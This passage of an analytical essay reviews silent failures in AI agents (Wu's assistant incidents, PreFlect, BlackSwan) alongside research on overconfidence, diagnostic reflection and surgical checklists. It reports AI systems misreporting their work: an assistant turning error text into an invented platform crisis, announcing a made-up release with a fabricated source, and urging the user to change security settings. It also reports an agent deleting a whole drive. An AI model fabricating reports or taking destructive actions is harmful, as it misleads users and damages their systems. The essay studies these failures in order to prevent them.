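*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and connects to its user through WhatsApp and Discord. Wu included only failures that reached the live system while every automated indicator still looked normal, and sorted them by how the error went unnoticed.

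| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between computer systems | 1 | The same commands worked on the development machine but failed on the Mac that ran the assistant |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program searched for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | A digest failed for two days with a message that hid the cause, an exhausted free quota |
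| Fabrication from errors | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days because macOS denied access to the disk |

Wu calls the fabrication class "fail-plausible", because the system turns an internal error into believable false output. A job that crashes may prompt someone to investigate, but a fluent report looks like a normal day's work. The invented crisis developed in five steps:

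1. A nightly job was using a language model to collect themes from about 290 notes. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted the program while it was writing a request to the model. The request was incomplete, and the server returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job printed its error messages to the same output channel as its results. The next program read that channel and stored the error messages as if they were themes from the notes.
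4. A second call asked a language model to find connections among the stored themes. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No test or monitor raised an alarm. Wu doesn't say how long this failure lasted or who noticed it, but failures in this class generally lasted hours to days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70 per cent of all 22 incidents. The most important repair was a single redirect that sent the job's log messages to a separate error channel, which kept them out of the model's input.

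Another fabrication began with an accurate list of research papers related to the user's project. A model writing the evening digest inferred that the project had been released, announced a version number that existed only in an internal change log, and invented a source for the news. In a third case, the system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change the computer's security settings.

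The remaining case shows that fabrication doesn't require a language model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, a simple backup program sent leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it. The review looked normal enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Checks that saw nothing and reported success

By the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and code. Partway through, Wu examined the first 15 incidents to see whether the further checks in place before each one could have caught it. None could have caught an incident fully, and two could have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, the fault belonged to a category that no check covered, like a cause on a missing branch of a fault tree.

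The guards that Wu added after the incidents did better than the original checks. Wu judged that they would fully or partly protect against a recurrence of 13 of the 15 incidents (87 per cent). This figure measures how well the operators encoded known failures, not how well they predicted new ones.

A failure that the checks stopped would never have entered the collection, so the zero is not very surprising and is little evidence of how many other failures the checks prevented. The 87 per cent is the judgment of the people who built the guards. They supported it by deliberately recreating 10 known incidents and 6 suspected weaknesses. The checks caught all 16, but only after the operators added guards for weaknesses that the exercise exposed.

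Some checks gave false negatives. During the 60 days of failed backups, the operators tested and rejected six explanations, including a faulty file format and a disconnected disk. macOS was also denying access to their diagnostic tools, so the tools returned nothing, and the program that collected their results recorded "normal/empty". This ordinary code made the closed-world assumption by treating a failed check as evidence that there was nothing to find. The operators corrected it by recording denied access as a separate result.

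In another case, 67 checks passed for months because a program read their instructions from the wrong field, found nothing and ran an empty command. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught but didn't. Introducing a fault tests whether *d* is above zero, which a long history of passes cannot show.

Wu's categories and counts come from one system with one human operator. Claude helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and no independent reviewer classified the incidents. The reports are public, so others could check them. But the collection contains only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't show the longest time a failure went unnoticed or the true share of failures that people catch.

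### Which parts resemble WYSIATI

The failed folder creation, if it happened, was an ordinary software fault. A two-line script that ran mkdir and move without checking for errors would have done the same thing without any bias. It is unclear whether the agent received an error message and overlooked it, or whether its tools never passed one on. Only in the first case would the agent have ignored evidence in its context.

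The agent's next steps resemble WYSIATI. It kept working as if the folder existed without ever looking at the destination, and what it saw in the working folder was consistent with that assumption. An incident reported on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, does not show this pattern. In that case the move had succeeded, and a quoting error turned a command to remove one empty folder into one that deleted files across the drive.

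In the invented crisis, the first three steps were also ordinary faults. The fourth step resembles WYSIATI because the model made a coherent story from the text it received and didn't allow for the missing themes. But it had been instructed to find connections, so it may have been complying with a request that its input couldn't support. Wu calls the result "confident", which describes the tone of the writing, not a measured probability.

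Wu suggests that the model wrote about a platform crisis because that is the most likely story to surround error codes. That explanation would be closer to availability bias than to WYSIATI, but Wu didn't test it. A researcher could rerun the fourth step with the same error messages and explicitly allow the model to reply that its input is unusable. If the crisis disappeared from the output, the original instructions would explain much of the result.

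The invented software release fits WYSIATI better. The papers were real and relevant, and the model took them as support for an event it had no information about. In another of Wu's incidents, the agent wrote notes to a file named HEARTBEAT.md, apparently taking it for an ordinary file. The system reserved that file for a special function, and any text in it served as an instruction to the model to answer with a short code, which the system then deleted. The user received no replies for 13 hours. The file's function was hidden state, and the agent assumed the usual one, as agents did in several of the household and app tasks.

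A model can also make a false report when it has the correct information. In *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again*, DeLong describes a scheduled job on OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Wu's assistant also uses. A script correctly produced a message saying there were no new briefs to send, but the job then passed that message through a language model, which apparently found an old brief in its context and reported it as newly finished. The proposed fix was to send the script's message directly.

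## Asking how a judgment or an action could be wrong

The agent that lost the files and the assistant that invented a crisis both relied on material that fit what they were already doing. One remedy is to ask, before going further, what would make the judgment or action wrong. Psychologists tried this with people long before anyone built it into agents.

### Reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that it was right. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions this way. They then answered ten more, but before choosing each answer they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both options.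 This took about three minutes per question.

Koriat and colleagues measured overconfidence as the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. Overconfidence at one level can hide underconfidence at another, so they also used a calibration score:

*C* = Σₖ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² / *N*

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers assigned probability *p*ₖ, *c*ₖ is the share of those answers that were correct, and *N* is the total number of answers. A perfect score is 0.

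Without the extra task, people were 72.0 per cent sure on average and right 62.9 per cent of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. With it, they were 69.7 per cent sure and right 66.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 2.8 points. The calibration score fell from 0.022 to 0.005, so the typical gap between stated probability and accuracy shrank from about 15 points to about 7. Nearly two thirds of the fall in overconfidence came from better answers and the rest from lower confidence, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own.

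A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Another 200 people chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. The table compares their answers with and without the writing task.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence, without → with (points) | Calibration score, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the chosen answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting it | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
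| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made almost no difference, presumably because people think of them anyway. The only statistically significant improvement was in the calibration of people who wrote a contradicting reason. Their advantage over people who wrote one reason of each kind is less certain than this suggests, since calibration scores fell by 0.006 in both groups. But when Koriat and colleagues had another 44 people write one reason for each answer before choosing, calibration did not improve. People who wrote both reasons often used the contradicting one only to qualify the supporting one.

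Participants found contrary reasons hard to produce. Of the 66 people asked for one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. (The improvement remained significant with them included.)

People also made little use of the contrary reasons they did write. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at about zero with the strength of the first reason against it. Participants seem to have become a little less sure in general, but not more so for the answers they had the best reasons to doubt.

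Giving contrary reasons worked here without any new facts. So did rating the unseen side of a legal dispute, which cut the gap between predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. Both remedies work only if people already remember something relevant. An agent that has not read the job schedule can write "a job may use this folder" as a contrary reason, but it cannot find out whether one does by writing more reasons.

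### Structured reflection in diagnosis

Mamede and colleagues tested a similar remedy against availability bias in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). The participants were 36 doctors training in internal medicine in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. They first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they diagnosed those four again after a structured review of the findings. The table shows average accuracy scores, out of a possible 4.0.

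| Doctors | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Lookalike cases, quick diagnosis | Lookalike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year doctors showed the expected bias. They did worse on the lookalike cases and gave the earlier diagnosis about twice as often for cases that resembled one they had seen. Reflection recovered 0.48 of the 0.64 points they had lost. The first-year doctors did better on the lookalike cases than on the others, so they had no bias to correct, yet reflection raised their score too. Some of the second-year doctors' gain may therefore have come from a general benefit of a second look. The doctors did not reflect on the other four cases, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

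A related study, *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, produced the bias by having 38 doctors in training read a Wikipedia entry about a disease. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled that disease, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they had not read about.

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes such a review, in which the doctor examines one diagnosis fully before thinking of the next. To try to disprove a diagnosis, the doctor checks whether the patient lacks any symptoms that would be expected if it were right. This step uses missing symptoms as evidence, and it is easy to leave out. When 17 doctors in training explained the procedure on video, two did not clearly mention it.

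How much a missing symptom should count depends on how common it is with and without the disease. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis is 60 per cent likely, and that 90 per cent of patients with the disease have a fever, compared with 30 per cent of similar patients without it. If this patient has no fever, the probability falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

The calculation assumes that somebody took the patient's temperature. If the notes merely fail to mention a fever, the fall should be smaller.

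Reflection does not help everyone. In one study, guided reflection had no effect on medical students' diagnostic accuracy (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes another study, in which reflection improved the accuracy of doctors in training on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. The review adds that the doctors may have benefited simply from having more time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial whose writers objected that the Rotterdam study ignored the extra time reflection takes and that doctors would have to use reflection selectively.

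Students may gain less because they don't know which symptoms to expect. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, by Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, reports an experiment that fits this explanation. In it, 91 doctors in training in Brazil compared and contrasted diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. After seeing one case of a disease, doctors who had not studied the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely to give that diagnosis wrongly to a similar case, and their accuracy was 40 per cent lower. So knowing how the diseases differ protected doctors even though nobody had taught them a reflection procedure or told them to doubt their first answer.

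### Premortems and long lists of reasons

In a premortem, people look for reasons a plan could fail, rather than reasons an answer could be wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, the team reads them out, and the leader uses them to strengthen the plan. The exercise makes it normal for people to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

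Klein drew on experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. When people look back on an event, it is usually both past and certain, so the experiments separated the two factors. Certainty affected people's explanations more than tense did. People gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, for an event they were told to treat as certain. This suggests that "the project has failed; why?" should prompt more detail than "could the project fail?", but not that the detail is more accurate.

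Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem directly in 2010, using a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If eight out of ten similar plans succeed, a team that drops from 90 to 80 per cent sure has corrected an error, while one that drops to 60 per cent has made a larger error in the other direction. The participants were judging a plan on paper, so nobody could check their confidence against results, and the study doesn't show whether premortems lead to better decisions.

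Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. Koriat and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people showed much less hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along, after briefly explaining how the opposite outcome could have happened. But in a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people who had to list ten ways a historical conflict could have ended differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who had to list two. The first group seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives, much as the students who recalled twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves less assertive.

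If a premortem requires twenty reasons for failure, the difficulty of finding them might reassure the team. A language model may not react to difficulty this way, but the quota could still lead it to pad the list with weak objections.

### Criticising an agent's plan before it acts

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, gave an agent a catalogue of common planning errors and had a language model check each plan against it. They built the catalogue by running an agent three times on each of 100 question-answering tasks. They kept the 32 tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that a language model could compare good and bad attempts at the same task. This produced 68 diagnoses, which a model merged into four types of error. The researchers then removed one type as too specific, leaving three:

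- accepting an answer without checking it against every condition in the task
- persisting with a tool that has failed or cannot do the job
- relying on search snippets or summaries without reading the source properly

In one failed attempt, the agent had to find an actor who was in *Sleepy Hollow* and in all of the last six Harry Potter films. It chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* and the Harry Potter series but not in all of those six films.

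On a new task, PreFlect works in four steps:

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. A separate call to the same model reads the plan, the task, a list of tools and a summary of the agent's actions so far. It reports up to two errors from the catalogue, and only those likely to make the task fail.
3. If it reports an error, it revises the plan, using examples of past attempts that made or avoided the same error.
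4. The agent carries out the plan. If it gets stuck, it writes a new one, which goes through the same review.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. With GPT-4.1, the agent answered 46.1 per cent correctly on its own and 58.2 per cent with PreFlect. Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods that review work the agent has already done, each reached 49.7 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent scored 50.3 per cent alone, 52.7 per cent with the better of these two methods and 59.4 per cent with PreFlect.

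PreFlect's gains were less consistent on 100 short factual questions. It raised the number of correct answers from 72 to 83 with GPT-4.1 and from 76 to 81 with Gemini, but Self-Refine matched that result with Gemini. Running the 165 GAIA questions with GPT-4.1 cost $54.48 with PreFlect instead of $46.31, a modest increase of 18 per cent.

Most of PreFlect's benefit depended on the catalogue. With GPT-4.1, the GAIA scores convert to 76 correct answers for the agent alone and 96 with PreFlect. PreFlect got 83 without the catalogue, one more than the methods that review finished work, and 85 without the option to replan when stuck. The agent attempted each question only once in each version, so differences of a few questions could be chance. Still, a general instruction to find flaws in the plan apparently added little until the reviewer had examples of what tends to go wrong, which resembles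 the finding about doctors and knowledge of diseases.

One GAIA question asked for the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. The agent spent 14 steps on failed searches, then planned to recover the banner image from a web archive. The reviewer objected that the agent's web tool could not retrieve images, and revised the plan to read the text of the archived pages instead. The agent found a glossary of the symbols there and answered correctly by step 18. The objection needed no new observation. The agent's list of tools already described what the web tool could do, but the agent was not using that information.

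PreFlect's reviewer reported a serious error in 74 per cent of plans, even though it was instructed to ignore minor ones. Some of these were probably false alarms, since the agent could answer almost half the questions without review. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent can still find the answer with a revised plan. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with irreversible mistakes such as deleting an important file, but a wrong answer on GAIA damages nothing, so the results show better question answering but don't test whether the method prevents destructive actions.

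### Raising suspicions and testing them

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, add a test in the environment. They named their method BlackSwan, after the philosopher Karl Popper's example that any number of white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, while one black swan proves that they are not. It applies only to actions that would change something:

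1. The agent proposes an action and predicts what it will achieve.
2. Without looking at anything new, the agent lists up to five specific ways in which that prediction could be false. The prompt suggests five kinds: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, hidden state, and a mismatch with the wording of the task.
3. The agent tests these suspicions against what it has already seen or by reading more of the environment. It marks each one as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, which means that no available test can settle it.
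4. If it confirms any suspicion, the agent drafts a new action. Otherwise the action runs.

The list of doubts is fixed before testing starts. Oh and colleagues argue that a model that raises and checks doubts at the same time tends to choose doubts that seem easy to resolve.

They ran most of their tests on AppWorld, the simulated phone apps that Jiang and colleagues had used for ACCORD. ACCORD also checks actions against the environment, but it looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold. The two methods behaved differently on a task in which a user wanted to disable the alarms for meetings that some coworkers had cancelled by email.

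In both cases, the agent searched the inbox for "cancel meeting" and found messages from Stacy and Kristin. Under ACCORD, when the agent had disabled their alarms and was about to finish, the checking model searched again for "cancel", found no other cancelled work meetings, and approved. Under BlackSwan, the agent raised the possibility that someone had cancelled in different words. It searched for phrases such as "cannot make", found a message from Stephen with the subject "Skip this time?", and disabled all three alarms.

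Searching for "cancel" again could not have revealed Stephen's message, because it did not contain the word. In the earlier formula, *d* was zero for that message, however many times anyone repeated the search. The suspicion helped because it led to a search that could give a different result.

The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed with extended reasoning on or off. ACE, another baseline, gives the agent a set of strategies drawn from earlier tasks.

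| Method | Normal tasks, reasoning on | Challenge tasks, reasoning on | Normal tasks, reasoning off | Challenge tasks, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 72.4 | 58.4 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| ACE | 80.2 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
| ACCORD, rebuilt | 79.4 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 55.0 |
| BlackSwan | 88.3 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 81.5 |

Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description because its code was not public. Jiang and colleagues had themselves reported a higher score for this model on the challenge tasks, 69.8, and the rebuilt version reached 71.9 with three worked examples in its prompt instead of one. BlackSwan's lead on those tasks is therefore closer to 13 points than to the 21 in the table.

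The advantage held for other models. On the challenge tasks, BlackSwan raised completion from 12.2 to 27.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 53.0 to 73.9 for MiniMax M2.7 and from 77.5 to 83.5 for GLM-5.3-Flash. It also raised success on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 38.1 to 50.8 per cent. In the household game ALFWorld, the standard loop already succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time in this setup, leaving almost no room for improvement.

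These gains were expensive. With reasoning on, an average challenge task cost $0.447 under BlackSwan, compared with $0.130 under ACCORD and $0.047 in the standard loop. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 6 points at about nine times the cost.

An ablation of the method on the challenge tasks, with reasoning off, separately varied whether the agent looked for evidence for or against the action and whether it wrote its list before testing or formed its doubts as it went.

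| What the agent looked for | List fixed before testing | Doubts formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Evidence for the action | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for contrary evidence added 5.6 points when the agent had set its list in advance, but added nothing otherwise. This resembles the finding that contradicting reasons helped people more than supporting ones, though a general intention to look for flaws was not enough.

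But even the weakest of the four versions scored 72.6, compared with 48.0 for the standard loop, so about 25 of the 34 points BlackSwan gained don't depend on the direction of the search. They presumably come from checking actions at all, and from other additions such as a table that matches the words of the task to the apps' functions.

Forgotten actions are harder to catch, because the method reviews actions that the agent proposes. Oh and colleagues therefore added a final review, when the agent is about to finish, to check for parts of the task that are still undone. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 challenge tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, but these omissions were still the most common kind of error. The final review stopped the agent in 20.7 per cent of the tasks that the agent went on to fail, and in only 2.9 per cent of those it completed. The review is therefore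 informative, but it raised no confirmed objection in about four out of five failures.

### Reflection compared with new observations

A reviewer that only rereads the context can find facts the agent has overlooked, as PreFlect's reviewer did with the web tool, and can warn about common errors. But it cannot find out whether a particular job uses a particular folder. The agent can find that out by testing, provided that it thinks of the possibility and has a way to check it.

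Several results fit this distinction. In Jiang and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini did worse when it reviewed its actions without looking further. More thinking also did not replace looking in the AppWorld experiments. BlackSwan with reasoning off scored 81.5 on the challenge tasks and beat every baseline with reasoning on.

In 53 per cent of ACCORD's failures, no check had read anything from the app where the fault lay, compared with 11 per cent of BlackSwan's. In failed tasks, each ACCORD check made an average of 0.26 new readings of the environment, while each BlackSwan check made 0.91. These figures show that BlackSwan looked more and in more relevant places, but not that the extra looking caused its higher scores.

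No experiment has isolated the effect of new observations. PreFlect and BlackSwan used different models and tasks, so their gains of 12 and 26 points with reasoning on are not comparable. Oh and colleagues varied how the agent formed its suspicions, but never prevented it from testing them. A direct comparison would let one group of agents read the environment as usual and make another settle the same suspicions using only the existing context. If most of the gain came from recalling overlooked facts, the second group would do nearly as well as the first.

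Knowledge from training and information from the environment can also work together. In another AppWorld task, a user asked whether they had recently returned a crescent wrench. The agent searched the names of the returned items, found no match and was about to answer "no". ACCORD's checking model saw a returned "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" and still approved the answer. Under BlackSwan, the agent suspected from general knowledge that an adjustable wrench might count, so it looked up the product and found that the store classified it as a crescent wrench.

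BlackSwan's rule for unsettled suspicions could be dangerous outside a simulation. Suppose an agent about to delete a folder suspects that a backup job reads it, but gets "permission denied" when it tries to open the job schedule. If no other test can settle the matter, the agent marks the suspicion as deferred and deletes the folder, just as it would have if the schedule had shown no such job. An action can also run despite a confirmed suspicion, because after three redrafts of a step the method runs the last draft even if it failed the checks. Both rules keep an agent from getting stuck in a benchmark, where a wrong action means one failed task. But if nobody can undo a deletion, an unsettled suspicion should be enough to stop the agent.

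## Checklists in hospitals and checks on agents' actions

With a checklist, the agent answers the same questions, written in advance, each time it acts, whereas in the conjecture-and-refutation method it has to think of new doubts. Surgical teams have used checklists widely since 2009, but later studies have not matched the dramatic early results.

### Eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at eight hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The surgical team goes through the list aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items confirm a step, such as giving antibiotics within the last hour or counting the sponges. Others make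 people talk to each other. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss.

Haynes and colleagues recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist, and then followed 3,955 more in the same operating rooms. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a major complication, including death, fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

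The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes at the same time could have contributed to the drop. It took less than a year, so gradual improvement in surgery is unlikely to explain such a large drop. But the teams may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were measuring their results.

The study also tracked six of the steps on the list: evaluating the airway, monitoring blood oxygen, preparing for heavy blood loss, giving antibiotics on time, confirming the patient's identity and the operation, and counting sponges. The table shows the percentage of patients for whom teams completed all the steps that applied and the percentage who had complications, before and after the checklist.

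| Hospital | All six steps completed | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 11.6 → 7.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 → 55.3 | 7.8 → 6.3 |
| 3 | 30.8 → 51.0 | 13.5 → 9.7 |
| 4 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 7.5 → 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 5.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 → 18.1 | 10.1 → 9.7 |
| 7 | 46.7 → 92.1 | 12.4 → 8.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 → 51.7 | 6.1 → 3.6 |

The table shows no tendency for complications to fall most where these steps became much more common, as they should have if the steps explained the improvement. At hospital 1, complications fell by 4.6 percentage points even though teams were already completing the steps for 94 per cent of patients.

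The zeros for hospital 5 are misleading, because its teams almost never recorded a formal airway evaluation and so could not complete all six steps. But the share of its patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Antibiotics prevent such infections, so this step on the checklist probably helped there. The drop at hospital 1 needs another explanation. The checklist also introduced formal team briefings, which none of the hospitals had held before the study, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how well teams carried them out.

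### Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario began publishing hospitals' use of surgical checklists in July 2010, which led nearly all of them to adopt one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations in a three-month period before adoption with 106,370 in a three-month period after it, at 101 hospitals.

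After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death within 30 days or before leaving hospital fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving of deaths in the 2009 study.

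Ontario's patients faced much lower risks to begin with, partly because 61 per cent of the operations did not require a hospital stay. Urbach and colleagues also counted complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than the data that trained collectors gathered in the earlier study. Poor records could hide a fall in complications but are less likely to hide a fall in deaths.

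### Implementation, teamwork and study design

One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's teams filled in the checklist without really using it. Hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations in the first three months of reporting, and in at least 98 per cent after that. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted these figures. The province did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special programme to introduce the checklist.

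Comparing operations with complete and incomplete checklists doesn't show whether checklists prevent deaths. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, teams fully completed the checklist for only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower for patients whose teams fully completed it but 57 per cent higher for patients whose teams left it blank. The blank forms are unlikely to have caused the higher odds. Teams may have had no time for the checklist when operating on patients in immediate danger, who were already more likely to die.

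In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), David Urbach and Justin Dimick debated the evidence with Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande. Haynes and Gawande argued that the checklist works by improving communication, and that hospitals need support to introduce it well. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training had 22 per cent fewer deaths after inpatient surgery, while other hospitals in the state did not improve. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths had not fallen across the state, and that hospitals able to complete such a programme differ from the rest in other ways. Haynes and Gawande accepted that these teams were probably the most capable of improving, but argued that even they need a tool.

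The evidence from Scotland is somewhat stronger. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, but there was no such change among inpatients who didn't have surgery. A general improvement in hospital care therefore doesn't explain the fall, though other parts of the programme might.

Random assignment would help separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes. Urbach and Dimick describe a randomised trial in two hospitals, which found fewer complications with the checklist but no statistically significant reduction in deaths. They criticise the trial because staff knew which patients were in the checklist group, and because the analysis excluded patients whose teams had not followed the checklist. Excluding those patients creates the same problem as in the Dutch hospital.

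*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (Armstrong, Dutescu and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest recent review, covering 300 studies. Only 38 per cent of them described at all how teams completed the checklist. Among these, the benefits were clearer for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths. An earlier review of 25 studies, summarised by the patient-safety site PSNet, found fewer complications in poorer settings but no apparent benefit in developed countries. A hospital that introduces the checklist today should therefore expect a much smaller benefit than the 2009 result, especially if it already carries out most of the steps.

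### When the item is a possible diagnosis

A surgical team can check an item such as "sponges counted" by counting the sponges. An item on a diagnostic checklist may instead be a hypothesis, such as "consider appendicitis". A doctor can tick it after a moment's thought, without examining the patient again.

Experiments by Redelmeier and colleagues, discussed earlier, give indirect evidence about such lists. Naming more diagnoses made medical students more likely to recommend a brain scan, so naming a hypothesis can lead to a new observation. But the patient was hypothetical, so the experiment couldn't show whether the additional scans would have found anything.

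A list can also do harm if it omits the correct disease, because doctors tend to shift much of that disease's probability to the listed ones. A trial of a diagnostic checklist should therefore report results separately for cases where the list includes the correct disease and cases where it doesn't, since a good average could hide worse performance on the omitted diseases. It also helps to pair each hypothesis with a test, such as asking whether the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen.

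### Telling an agent to check its results

The easiest checklist to give an agent is another line in the prompt. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested one as part of a larger study of faulty tools. Six models worked on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In most runs, one tool call went wrong.

Some faults were loud, meaning that the tool returned an error message. It might time out, become unavailable or reject the name of a parameter. The quiet fault was a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with one item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of loud failures and 58.8 per cent of quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of comparable cases where the tool had worked. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when a value is wrong,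 they really noticed only about 44 per cent of the quiet failures:

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

Kraishan then repeated the tasks with an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. These 480 trials used two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of which reasons at length before answering. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary version and 2.5 points for the reasoning version, and neither change was statistically significant. Detection of quiet failures fell from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

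The reported statistics rule out an overall gain of more than about 5 points for the ordinary version and 8 for the reasoning version. But these overall figures include loud failures, which the agents already noticed most of the time. The result for quiet failures is less certain. Each condition had at most 96 of them (24 tasks, two runs and two models), so a real gain of ten points could have gone undetected. Both models also came from one family, and Kraishan tested only one wording.

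An earlier study by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, did find that a short disclaimer in the prompt helped models detect wrong tool outputs. Sun and colleagues asked the models to judge a single output, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the fault during a longer task. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may become less effective when the agent is also following a plan.

The instruction also didn't require the agent to look at anything new. Kraishan's faults occurred only once, so an agent that repeated a query after receiving a wrong balance would have seen a different number. The added line only had the agent check whether the result was as expected, which is hard to judge without a clear expectation. A second query would not help, though, if the server kept returning the same outdated value.

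### A shell command through three checks

A pre-action check tests a condition in the real environment and must pass before an agent's action runs. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built such checks for shell commands and code edits. They are ordinary programs, so they run even if the model doesn't inspect the environment itself.

To measure mistakes, Althoubi defines the correct outcome before anything runs. An action then succeeds, fails cleanly because the program refuses it, or fails silently by having the wrong effect without an error. For shell commands, the benchmark specifies only whether each command is valid. It contains 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of examples and 7,944 invalid ones that Althoubi made by introducing errors.

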